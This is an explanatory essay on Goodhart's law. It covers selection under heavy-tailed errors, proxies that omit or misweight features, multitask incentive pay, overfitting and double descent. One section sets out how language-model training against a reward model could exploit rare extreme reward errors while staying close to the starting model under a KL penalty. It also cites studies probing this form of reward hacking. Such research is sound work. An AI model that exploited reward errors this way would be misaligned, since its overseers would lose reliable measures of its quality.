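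The score becomes less informative among candidates who have passed a high bar, because their scores are all similar while their luck varies as much as before. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the correlation between *M* and *G* within the selected group tends to zero as the group gets smaller, but extremely slowly. They estimate that it remains usefully positive until the selected share falls to about exp(−1/(2*e*²)), which is about one candidate in 3,000 for *e* = 0.25.

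### When large errors are common

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. But suppose a clerk occasionally types 620 for a mark of 62. Most students' marks are as accurate as before, but the students at the very top of the list are there because of typing errors and are no better than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the effect of selection on the goal depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

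The next table shows this for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and three kinds of error. Each kind of error is independent of the goal and has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the overall correlation between proxy and goal is 0.76 in every column. In the last column, the probability of an error larger than *x* is proportional to *x*^−2.5 once *x* exceeds a minimum size, so doubling *x* makes such an error about 5.7 times rarer.

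| Share selected | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, exponential error | Average goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Top 15% | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Top 1% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Top one in a million | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Comparing a good candidate, whose goal value is 1, with a bad one, whose goal value is 0, shows why the columns differ. To clear the same bar, the bad candidate needs an error that is larger by 1. Under normal error, the larger error becomes relatively less likely as the bar rises, so raising the bar increasingly favours the good candidate.

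Exponential errors are memoryless, meaning that an error above any given level always has the same chance of exceeding that level by another 1. In this example, a good candidate is about 55 times as likely to pass as a bad one for any bar above 1. Raising the bar further removes good and bad candidates in the same proportion, so the average goal stays at 0.77, a plateau called weak Goodhart.

Under power-law error, the extra 1 that a bad candidate needs from error gets easier to find as the bar rises. With the bar at 2, the good candidate is 5.7 times as likely to pass as the bad one. With the bar at 10 the ratio is 1.3, and at 100 it is 1.03. When selection is this strict, candidates pass because of huge errors, and the goal hardly affects which ones pass. The average goal among those that pass peaks at about 0.85 and then falls back towards 0.50, its value with no selection.

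El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this decline strong Goodhart. They also show that the correlation within the selected group turns negative and can get as low as −0.5. A worse candidate needs a larger error to reach the cutoff, and when errors follow a power law, those larger errors also overshoot the cutoff by more. The highest scores in the group therefore tend to belong to the worse candidates.

The correlation in the whole population doesn't distinguish the three cases. A cautious trial could also mislead, because at the top 15% the proxy with power-law error gives the best results of the three.

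### A rule of thumb, and how far to trust it

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn their result into a rough limit on selection. They suggest that if the correlation between proxy and goal is *ρ*, selecting a smaller share than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is the top 48% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These numbers are alarming, since few measures in education or hiring correlate with anything at 0.9, but they rest on strong assumptions. The error must be independent of the goal and follow a power law, and the goal must have a bounded range. The derivation also assumes that the error is small compared with the spread of the goal, and the rule drops constant factors. For the power law in the table, a correlation of 0.9 actually puts the turning point at about the top 10%. With normal error there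 is no turning point at any correlation. A correlation of 0.9 is a good reason to check the size of the largest errors before selecting the top few per cent, but not to stop at half.

The limit is also much too strict when the goal itself has a power-law tail. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, an extremely high score most likely comes from an extremely good candidate, and the correlation at the top approaches 1. If the error's tail is heavier, selection eventually does harm, but it may have to be far stricter than the limit first. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, harm began when selecting about one candidate in four million, whereas the rule would have set the limit at one in 256.

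They also looked at log-normal errors, which are heavy-tailed but less so than a power law. Their numerical results suggest that the goal rises, falls and then rises again above its earlier peak. They could not prove this and warn that the computation may be unreliable.

### When the error depends on the goal

All these results so far assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is often false. An exam may be harsh on unusually original students, for example, so that the error is negative exactly where ability is high. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption. They define four outcomes by what happens as the threshold on *M* rises as far as it can go:

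| Outcome | Correlation of *M* and *G* within the selected group | Expected goal within the selected group |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Any | Approaches its minimum |

"Strong" has a narrower meaning here than in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper. The power-law column above counts only as weak, because the goal falls back to its average of 0.50 rather than to its minimum of 0. The paper's wider meaning is more useful to a regulator deciding when to stop, since any decline means the selection has gone too far.

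Majka and El-Mhamdi first take the case where the goal and the error are jointly normal, with covariance *c*, and the goal varies more than the error does. If the goal again has variance 1, the expected goal above a high threshold *m* is approximately

*m* × (1 + *c*) / (1 + *e*² + 2*c*)

When *c* = 0, this is the earlier formula, and for *e* = 0.5 each point of score is worth 0.8 points of goal. If *c* = 0.25, so that the measure overrates good candidates, a point is worth only 0.71. If *c* = −0.25, a point is worth 1.0, because a high score indicates a better candidate when the measure underrates good ones. In every case, as the threshold rises, the goal keeps growing while the correlation within the selected group falls to zero, a pattern called benign Goodhart.

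In the benign case, checking whether a proxy still predicts quality among the people selected can mislead. Among the highest scorers, the correlation will be close to zero whether the goal is still rising, as it is here, or has reached a plateau, as with exponential error. To distinguish the two cases, the regulator has to compare groups selected at different thresholds.

Dependence does much more damage when the error is heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the goal is never negative and the largest errors occur where it is closest to zero. As the threshold rises, options with huge errors make up more of the selection, and the expected goal of the selected options approaches zero, the worst possible value. They found that the expected goal falls faster as the threshold rises when the error has a lighter tail. This does not make heavy tails safer, because a lighter tail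 also means that fewer options pass a given threshold. When the same share of options is selected, the difference disappears as that share approaches zero, and the expected goal shrinks in proportion to the share.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case. The error averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the goal, so most routine checks would not detect a problem. But the error's tail is slightly heavier when the goal's value is lower. As selection tightens, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

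El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation of a recommendation algorithm. A user's tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has shown them, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest goal score was 56,539, but the setting with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the goal. They don't present this as strong evidence about real recommenders, but it does show that a high correlation over random options is a poor guide to how well the single option an optimiser chooses will serve the goal.

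### Heavy tails in the training of language models

Developers often train a language model to produce responses that score well on a reward model, another model trained to predict human judgements. Since reward models make errors, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which for a new distribution *P* and an old one *Q* is the sum of *P* × log(*P*/*Q*) over all possible outputs. They hope that a model that stays close to where it started can't exploit the errors much.

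Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, which they define as having extreme values that become rarer more slowly than in any exponential distribution. Suppose the starting model's average reward is zero, but its reward exceeds a large value *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A reward above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion responses. If a new model produces such a response 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the starting model, the average reward rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence between the two models is only about 0.15. If the new model instead produces a reward above a million once in 100,000 responses, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003.

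So a model can have an arbitrarily high reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues also proved that a tiny divergence limits how far a light-tailed quantity can rise. If the usefulness of the responses is light-tailed, it stays close to its starting level however high the reward climbs. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, although users are no worse off here than with the starting model.

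The trick doesn't work when the reward is light-tailed. If the chance of exceeding *t* were exp(−*t*), either of the two changes would require a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues show that if error and usefulness are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty increases the usefulness of the responses without limit.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy tails proves that the bad models exist, but not that training will find them. They think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence will more likely grow together, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. Once the average reward is large, making the rare exploits more extreme raises reward more than making the ordinary responses good.

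They then examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Rewards looked approximately normal for the small model on 30,000 random strings of text and for Starling on 16,000 strings written by a chat model. Starling's rewards on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that Starling overrated, but the best ones had only modest rewards, and the chat model would almost certainly never write them. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would require a divergence of more than 13 and increase the reward by less than 0.03.

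These are measurements of the reward, and a light-tailed reward only suggests a light-tailed error. Researchers have found that heavy optimisation against reward models reduces quality, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the goal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero except for options whose goal value lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error is unbiased and light-tailed, but the very highest scores come almost entirely from these mediocre options.

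Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, note that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt. Their own small reward model did too, so they made its rewards artificially heavy-tailed by raising each reward's absolute value to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. They then trained a language model on these rewards with a KL penalty, using the score from a stronger reward model as a stand-in for real quality. That score first rose and then collapsed.

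This transformation never changes which of two responses has the higher reward, so someone who generated a hundred responses and kept the one with the highest reward would keep the same one either way. But training responds to the size of the rewards, so a few enormous ones can dominate it. The experiment supports the mechanism that Kwa and colleagues described, but it doesn't show that reward models naturally produce such extreme rewards.

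Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail of the reward for each of 500 prompts and found that it ranged from light to heavy. *Best-of-Tails* uses "heavy" in a different sense from the earlier measurements, so this result does not contradict them. Its rewards have a fixed maximum, and a heavy tail means that many responses score close to that maximum. A reward with a maximum cannot produce the unlimited gains in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

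Measuring the tail of the error itself requires knowing the true quality of the responses with the most extreme rewards, but ordinary sampling hardly ever produces such responses. Kwa and colleagues expect that rewards from other sources may be heavy-tailed. They give the example of an AI system that trades shares and is rewarded with its profits, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would remove the danger in the theorem, but the system would then receive the same reward for a huge loss, however large it was.

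## Sacrificing what the proxy leaves out

Even an error-free proxy can fail if it leaves out part of the goal. If a school rewards only test scores, its teachers have a reason to move time from class discussion to spelling. A more accurate spelling test would not remove that reason.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. In the model, the world has several features that people value, and the goal rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, one feature can increase only if another decreases. Each feature has a lowest possible value. The proxy rises with every feature it counts, but it leaves out at least one. An optimiser changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resources allow. The paper describes the optimiser as a robot whose designer can't list everything they care about, but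 the mathematics doesn't require a robot.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks posts for its users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The goal is the sum of these four values, and because users have limited attention, the sum of the squares of the values cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. As the site optimises this proxy, the goal rises, levels off and then falls. They found the same pattern when the proxy counted any other pair of the four values.

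Suppose the site starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Optimisation first raises the total to 20, the highest it can reach, with all four features at 5. But the proxy is only 10 at that point and can still reach 14.1, so optimisation continues past this state. It ends with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and diversity and well-being at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

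### An example with two features

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a simpler case. People care about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and the goal is *x* + *y*. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. Neither feature can go below zero, and the resource limit is

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

Each further unit of a feature therefore uses twice as many resources as the one before. The best state has both features at about 3.32, which gives a goal value of 6.64.

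At (3, 3) the two features use only 16 of the 20 units. The table follows an optimiser that uses the 4 spare units first and then cuts beauty to increase happiness further.

| Stage | *x* | *y* | Goal | *y* lost per further unit of *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| The slack runs out | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| Break-even | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Late stage | 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 | 11 |
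| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | |

Once the slack runs out, further optimisation loses more beauty than it gains in happiness, and the trade gets steadily worse. Gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness means losing two units of beauty.

Optimising the same proxy can also leave the goal higher than it started. From (2, 2) there is more slack, so happiness rises to 4 before beauty has to fall, and the goal rises from 4 to 6. The goal then falls along the same curve to 4.25, losing seven eighths of the gain.

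### Why the omitted features end at their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world in their model settles in a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value in that state.

To prove this, suppose that the proxy is at its maximum while some omitted feature is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly would not affect the proxy, but would free some resources. The optimiser could use these to increase a feature that the proxy does count. That would raise the proxy, so it cannot have been at its maximum. At (4, 2), for instance, giving up 0.1 of beauty allows 0.024 more happiness. This trade lowers the goal by 0.076, but the proxy counts only the gain in happiness.

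The proof holds however little the proxy leaves out. Maximising a proxy that counts 99 features out of 100 still pushes the hundredth to its minimum. The proof also doesn't require the goal to rise with the features that the proxy counts, so, as Neth points out, it covers proxies that people chose only because they correlated with the goal. If the goal is *x* alone and people maximise *y* because the two usually go together, *x* still ends at its minimum, however strong the correlation was beforehand.

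The proof requires the features to compete. The model assumes that an optimiser can always lower one feature without changing the others, which is often false. A school that stopped heating its classrooms would save money, but its test scores would probably fall, so even a school that cares only about scores has a reason to keep the heating on. The features most at risk are those that take resources to maintain and contribute little to the score.

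The theorem also describes only the final state. The optimiser in the table wasted nothing on the way there, but the model allows much worse paths. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that destroys a large amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in a counted one. In that case, the best policy is to switch the robot off immediately.

### The original condition for serious harm

Driving a feature to its minimum isn't always bad. Suppose the resource limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the goal is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*, where neither feature can be negative. Setting *x* = 0 and *y* = 5 maximises both the proxy and the goal. A theorem showing that optimising a proxy causes harm therefore needs some further condition on what people value.

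Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is compactness. For any level of the goal, the set of states that reach at least that level within the resource limit must be closed and bounded. The features' minimum values don't restrict this set. The condition roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any one direction must either exceed the resource limit or bring the goal below the chosen level. It holds, for example, when the value of putting more resources into any one feature shrinks towards zero, given two further technical assumptions.

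They prove that compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm, provided an omitted feature can fall low enough. Neth's example meets the condition. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would end at 4.32 and the goal at −5.68, and a lower minimum would make the result worse.

Neth objects that this condition is too weak, because it does not imply that optimising the proxy does harm in the actual world. Beauty in the example cannot fall below zero, which is why an optimiser starting from (2, 2) ends up better off. The website also has a floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the website meets the conditions of their theorem, but the theorem assumes that lowering a feature always frees resources. With a limit on the sum of squares, pushing diversity below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. The optimiser would therefore stop at zero, and the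 total would end at 14.1, even if diversity could go lower.

His other objection is that the condition is too strong, since it excludes any goal with a lower bound. Suppose the goal is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x* + *y*)) instead of *x* + *y*. This lies between 0 and 1 and ranks the states in the same order. The optimiser takes the same path, and the goal value still falls, from 0.998 at the starting point (3, 3) to 0.986. But every feasible state now has a goal value of at least 0, and the feasible states extend without limit if one ignores the minimum values, so compactness fails. Rescaling the goal in this way seems irrelevant to whether a proxy has failed.

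### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires at least one omitted feature to be above its minimum in every feasible state where the goal is highest. By the theorem, maximising the proxy pushes all the omitted features to their minimum, so under Minimal Balance the result cannot be the best feasible state. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, with the proxy representing only some of them. Minimal Balance then means that a fair settlement would give something to at least one of the people the proxy leaves out.

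This modest assumption requires only agreement on which states are best, not a numerical scale for the goal. But it proves little, because it holds in the example for any starting state, including (2, 2), where maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing.

*Actual Balance* adds a comparison with the present. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave the goal below where it started. This result needs only a ranking of states from better to worse. In the example, the best state without any beauty has a goal value of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where the goal is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where it is 4.

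The step from Actual Balance to its conclusion is short, so nearly all the difficulty is in deciding whether Actual Balance holds. Neth gives the example of a university department that rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. The department's research might still be good if each paper were slightly less significant. But if a department full of insignificant papers would be worse than the present one, however many papers it published, then Actual Balance holds. People can often judge this without measuring the goal. Actual Balance does not always hold. During a famine, a government that maximised only calories might well leave people better off than they were.

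Neth also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible value of the goal minus its value where the proxy peaks, which is about 2.4 in the example. Actual proxy loss is the goal's present value minus its value where the proxy peaks. This is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). If finding out the true goal and pursuing it takes away less value than the ideal loss, doing so is better than maximising the proxy. This comparison assumes that the proxy reaches its maximum. Someone who started at (3, 3) and stopped when the slack ran out would be only 0.06 short of the best state, so the outcome depends heavily on whether anyone can tell when to stop.

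These results all concern the long run and don't show how quickly the omitted features decline or whether the goal rises first. Under Actual Balance, the goal might fall from the first step. The basic model contains no uncertainty, although Neth sketches a version in which each feature stands for its expected value. The basic model also leaves out strategic behaviour and outside events. An optimiser with less control over the world than the model assumes may never get any feature down to its minimum.

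### Counting everything with the wrong weights

Adding the missing features to the proxy does not guarantee a good outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that rise with every feature people value but trade them off at the wrong rates. Maximising such a proxy avoids waste, because it leads to a state where no feature can increase unless another decreases. But many states have this property, and some may be very bad. They proved that for any such state, however low its value, there is a proxy that counts every feature and still leads there.

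They give the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals. Some proxies increase with both meals and satisfaction, but are highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its minimum.

In the happiness and beauty example, the harm depends on how much the proxy undervalues beauty. With the proxy *x* + *y*/20, the optimiser ends at (4.25, 0), as it would if the proxy ignored beauty entirely. With *x* + *y*/2, it ends at about (3.74, 2.74), where the goal is 6.47, within 3% of the best possible, even though the proxy gives beauty only half the weight it should. Cross and colleagues show that catastrophic proxies exist, but acknowledge that they have not shown how likely training is to produce one.

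### Paying for the task that can be measured

Economists had studied a similar problem thirty years earlier, with employees in place of optimisers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, began with a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while critics thought teachers would neglect creative thinking and written expression to drill the basic skills on the test, and that a fixed salary would be better.

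In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks at some personal cost. The employer benefits from all the tasks but can measure only some. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a rate *α* for each unit of measured performance. If a teacher has one measured task and one unmeasured task, and the measurement is perfect, the best rate is

*α* = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and *d* is how much unmeasured effort the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured effort. So the employer should pay for the value of the extra effort minus the value of the effort it displaces. If the measurement is noisy, the best rate is closer to zero, because performance pay then makes the teacher's income unpredictable and the employer has to compensate the teacher for the risk.

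To see the effect of different rates, suppose *d* is one half and *B*₁ is 1. Let *u* and *v* be the changes in tested and untested effort from their levels under a fixed salary, and let these changes cost the teacher (*u*² + *v*² + *uv*)/2. The last two columns show the value of the changed effort minus this cost. Pay cancels out because the teacher receives what the school spends.

| Pay rate *α* | Tested effort | Untested effort | Net gain if *B*₂ = 1 | Net gain if *B*₂ = 2 |
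|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | +0.33 | −0.17 | +0.13 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | +0.67 | −0.33 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| 1 | +1.33 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 1.5 | +2.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −1.50 |

When untested effort is worth as much as tested effort, raising the bonus rate helps only up to 0.5. Paying the full value of tested effort, which would be right if that effort were the only task, achieves nothing overall. When untested effort is worth twice as much as tested effort, any bonus does harm and a fixed salary is best, even though the test is perfectly accurate and the teacher responds strongly to pay.

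The result reverses when the tasks support each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, *d* is negative and the employer should pay more than *B*₁. The harm in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also depends on the measured and unmeasured features competing.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case, a building contractor can spend time either on finishing punctually, which the homeowner can measure, or on courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot. The contractor cares only about the total time spent, not how it is divided, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the contractor to spend all their time on finishing punctually, so the best contract pays a fixed price. A fixed price is best even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, whereas earlier theories had explained weak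 incentives mainly by workers' dislike of risk. Real contractors presumably wouldn't give up all care for a tiny bonus, and if they respond less strongly, a modest bonus could be worthwhile.

A fixed wage works in this model only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy working up to a point and, within that limit, are willing to divide their time as the employer prefers. By contrast, the optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would preserve an omitted feature only if doing so improved the proxy.

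Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from models focused narrowly on performance pay to employees with many tasks and to incentives other than money. MIT Sloan reports his practical advice as "Don't incentivize competing tasks". He also mentioned the Gulf oil spill, where strong incentives for output may have compromised safety.

Some patterns in business fit the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of fast-food chains in which franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. In the model, this is because franchisees also own the restaurant's long-term value and so have a reason to look after it, while a manager with a large sales bonus and no stake in that value might run the place down. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite a study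 of electronics firms, which were more likely to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure. They derive two explanations for this finding. In the first, independent representatives profit from their customers' goodwill, so they need a strong commission to keep them from neglecting current sales, and strong commissions are costly when sales are hard to measure. Employment transfers the value of the goodwill to the firm, which removes the competing reward. In the second, employment makes it easier for the firm to stop salespeople from selling other companies' products on the side. The finding supports the idea that measurement matters, but it doesn't show which tasks were competing.

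In the model, it can also help to divide the work differently. If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught reasoning, the school could pay the first by results without drawing effort away from reasoning. Holmstrom and Milgrom found it best to put the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and those that are hardest to measure in another, even when the two workers were identical. But some tasks can't be separated. For example, a worker on a production line decides both how fast and how carefully to work.

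## Proxies that fail under new conditions or without a causal link

People usually adopt a proxy because it has correlated with the goal in the cases they have seen. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches cases unlike those, where the correlation may not hold. In causal Goodhart, raising the proxy may not advance the goal even in familiar cases, because the proxy does not cause the goal.

Height is a fair proxy for skill at basketball. A coach who knows only the heights of two strangers would do well to pick the one who is 2.05 metres tall over the one who is 1.75. But a pituitary disorder made Robert Wadlow the tallest person on record, at 2.72 metres, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Such disorders explain hardly any of the differences in height among ordinary players, so data on those players could not have shown what happens at 2.72 metres.

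Sometimes the relationship between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but people have fitted too simple a formula to the range they could observe. In other cases the relationship itself changes at some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings in those winds go with more damage than the usual formula predicts.

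### Why moderate optimisation gives no warning

Normally distributed error never produced a turning point in the exam example, but a limit on which options are possible can create one. Suppose the proxy *M* and the goal *G* are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and no option can exist outside the circle *M*² + *G*² = 25. An option that scores 4 on the proxy can then have a goal value of at most 3, and one that scores 5 must have a goal value of 0.

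| Proxy score | Average goal value at that score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.39 |
| 3.65 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 2.59 |
| 4.5 | 1.98 |
| 4.9 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0 |

The goal peaks at a proxy score of about 3.65, and fewer than one option in 7,000 scores that high. Someone who tested the proxy on a thousand random options would find a correlation of 0.8 and no sign that the goal declines at higher scores. Picking the highest-scoring 1% of those options would work about as well as the correlation predicts. Testing another thousand would hardly help, because the limit matters only for options that random sampling almost never produces. To find the turning point, the tester needs to include options as extreme as those the optimiser will eventually choose.

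### Overfitting

Statisticians face the same problem whenever they fit a curve to data. Suppose the true relationship is *y* = *x* + *x*²/2, but a statistician has only seven measurements of *y*, at *x* = −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each measurement has an independent random error with a variance of 1. The statistician fits polynomials of rising degree and, for each one, chooses the coefficients that minimise the training error, which is the average squared distance between the curve and the measurements.

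Training error is the proxy here. The statistician wants a small test error, meaning a curve close to the true relationship at new values of *x*. The table gives both, averaged over all possible measurement errors. One test uses the points halfway between the measurements, and the other uses *x* = 4, one step beyond the last measurement.

| Degree of the curve | Training error | Test error between the points | Test error at *x* = 4 |
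|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat line) | 7.86 | 4.91 | 100 |
| 1 (sloping line) | 3.71 | 2.10 | 36.7 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 36.7 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 244 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.06 | 3,431 |

Training error falls at every step, because each family of curves includes all the simpler ones. With seven coefficients, the last curve can pass through all seven measurements exactly. Test error falls only until degree 2. After that, the extra coefficients fit the measurement errors, which forces the curve to bend more and more sharply.

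The fifth-degree curve looks tolerable between the measured points, where it is closer to the truth than a sloping line. Beyond them, at *x* = 4, its error is nearly seven times the line's. A check between the points would therefore have favoured the curve, even though the line is the better choice of the two beyond them.

At *x* = 4 the sloping line and the fourth-degree curve are equally wrong. The curve follows noise, and the line is too simple to follow the real bend. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute many extremal failures in machine learning to underfitting, which is the line's problem. The simple model omits terms that are too small to notice in the observed range but become large outside it.

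In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that overfitting is an instance of what he named the strong version of Goodhart's law. Developers want a model that does well on new data, but they have to train it on the data they have. Because the two objectives are similar, improving one at first improves the other. Once the similarity no longer helps, further training keeps improving the proxy but makes the goal worse, often much worse than if nobody had optimised at all. Sohl-Dickstein adds that the optimiser's curse can't explain this decline.

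The table shows the decline he describes. The stronger claim is that the goal ends up worse than it would with no optimisation. The table supports this only at *x* = 4, where the sixth-degree curve has an error of 3,431 and the flat line has an error of 100. Between the points, the sixth-degree curve's error is still less than half the flat line's.

Sohl-Dickstein extends the argument to school tests, bonuses for scientific publications and much else, and calls these examples "possibly facile". Teachers and scientists respond to how others judge them, whereas measurements don't change when somebody fits a curve to them.

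### Double descent

Sohl-Dickstein's own demonstration shows that fitting the data exactly does not always make a model erratic elsewhere. He fitted models with 4, 10 and 10,000 parameters to the same ten data points. The 4-parameter model could not hit every point but ran smoothly near them. The 10-parameter model hit every point but swung wildly elsewhere. The 10,000-parameter model also hit every point but stayed smooth between them.

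In double descent, a model's test error falls as the model gets larger, rises to a peak around the size at which it can first fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues made the effect well known in machine learning around 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to about three decades earlier.

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are *n* observations and *p* parameters, the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the noise has variance 1. When several sets of parameters fit the data perfectly, the method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. On average, noise then adds this much to the test error:

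*p* / (*n* − *p* − 1) if *p* is below *n* − 1

*n* / (*p* − *n* − 1) if *p* is above *n* + 1

With 20 observations, noise adds 1.1 to the prediction error for 10 parameters, 18 for 18 parameters and 20 for 22 parameters, but only 1.05 for 40 parameters and 0.11 for 200. When the number of parameters is close to the number of observations, there is little choice in how to fit the data, and the fit may require enormous coefficients. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) explains the peak through the smallest singular value of the input matrix, which measures how well the data determine the least certain combination of parameters. A value near zero greatly magnifies the noise. With many more parameters, there are many perfect fits, and the method can choose one with small coefficients.

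Neural networks behave similarly. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) describes image classifiers trained on pictures, 20% of which had noisy labels. Networks just large enough to fit all the labels did so with sharp changes around each training picture, while much larger networks fitted them smoothly.

The number of parameters is a poor measure of optimisation pressure. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) shows that the second descent in the error curve disappears if one counts effective parameters, which measure how much freedom a model uses when it predicts new cases. Beyond the peak, adding raw parameters reduces the effective number, so error plotted against effective parameters follows an ordinary U-shaped curve.

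*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that size alone doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the regression above, the fit with 200 parameters is nearly free of noise but misses nine tenths of the variation that the true relationship would explain. Large models do well when the rule for choosing among perfect fits happens to suit the problem.

Double descent therefore gives little reason to expect that optimising other proxies further will eventually help. Training error is zero at the peak and beyond it, so the second descent happens among solutions that score equally well on the proxy. Most proxies outside statistics have no best possible score. The Hanoi authorities could always receive more rat tails, and their scheme had nothing like a preference for mild solutions.

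### Animals that follow a misleading cue

Animals also rely on relationships that held in the past. A male that mates with anything large, brown and shiny leaves offspring as long as only females of his species fit that description. In September 1981, two entomologists near Dongara, in Western Australia, saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Females of this species are large and cannot fly, so the males search for them from the air. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) suggests that the colour of the glass and the light reflecting from its small bumps attracted the males.

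The two men put four of the short brown bottles on open ground. Within half an hour, beetles had landed on two of them, and the men counted six males in total (KUNC, 2013). No beetle left its bottle unless someone removed it. One stayed on while ants bit his genitals, and a dead male covered in ants lay about an inch from the same bottle. According to Crew's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, the males ignored bottles of other shades and bottles that still contained beer.

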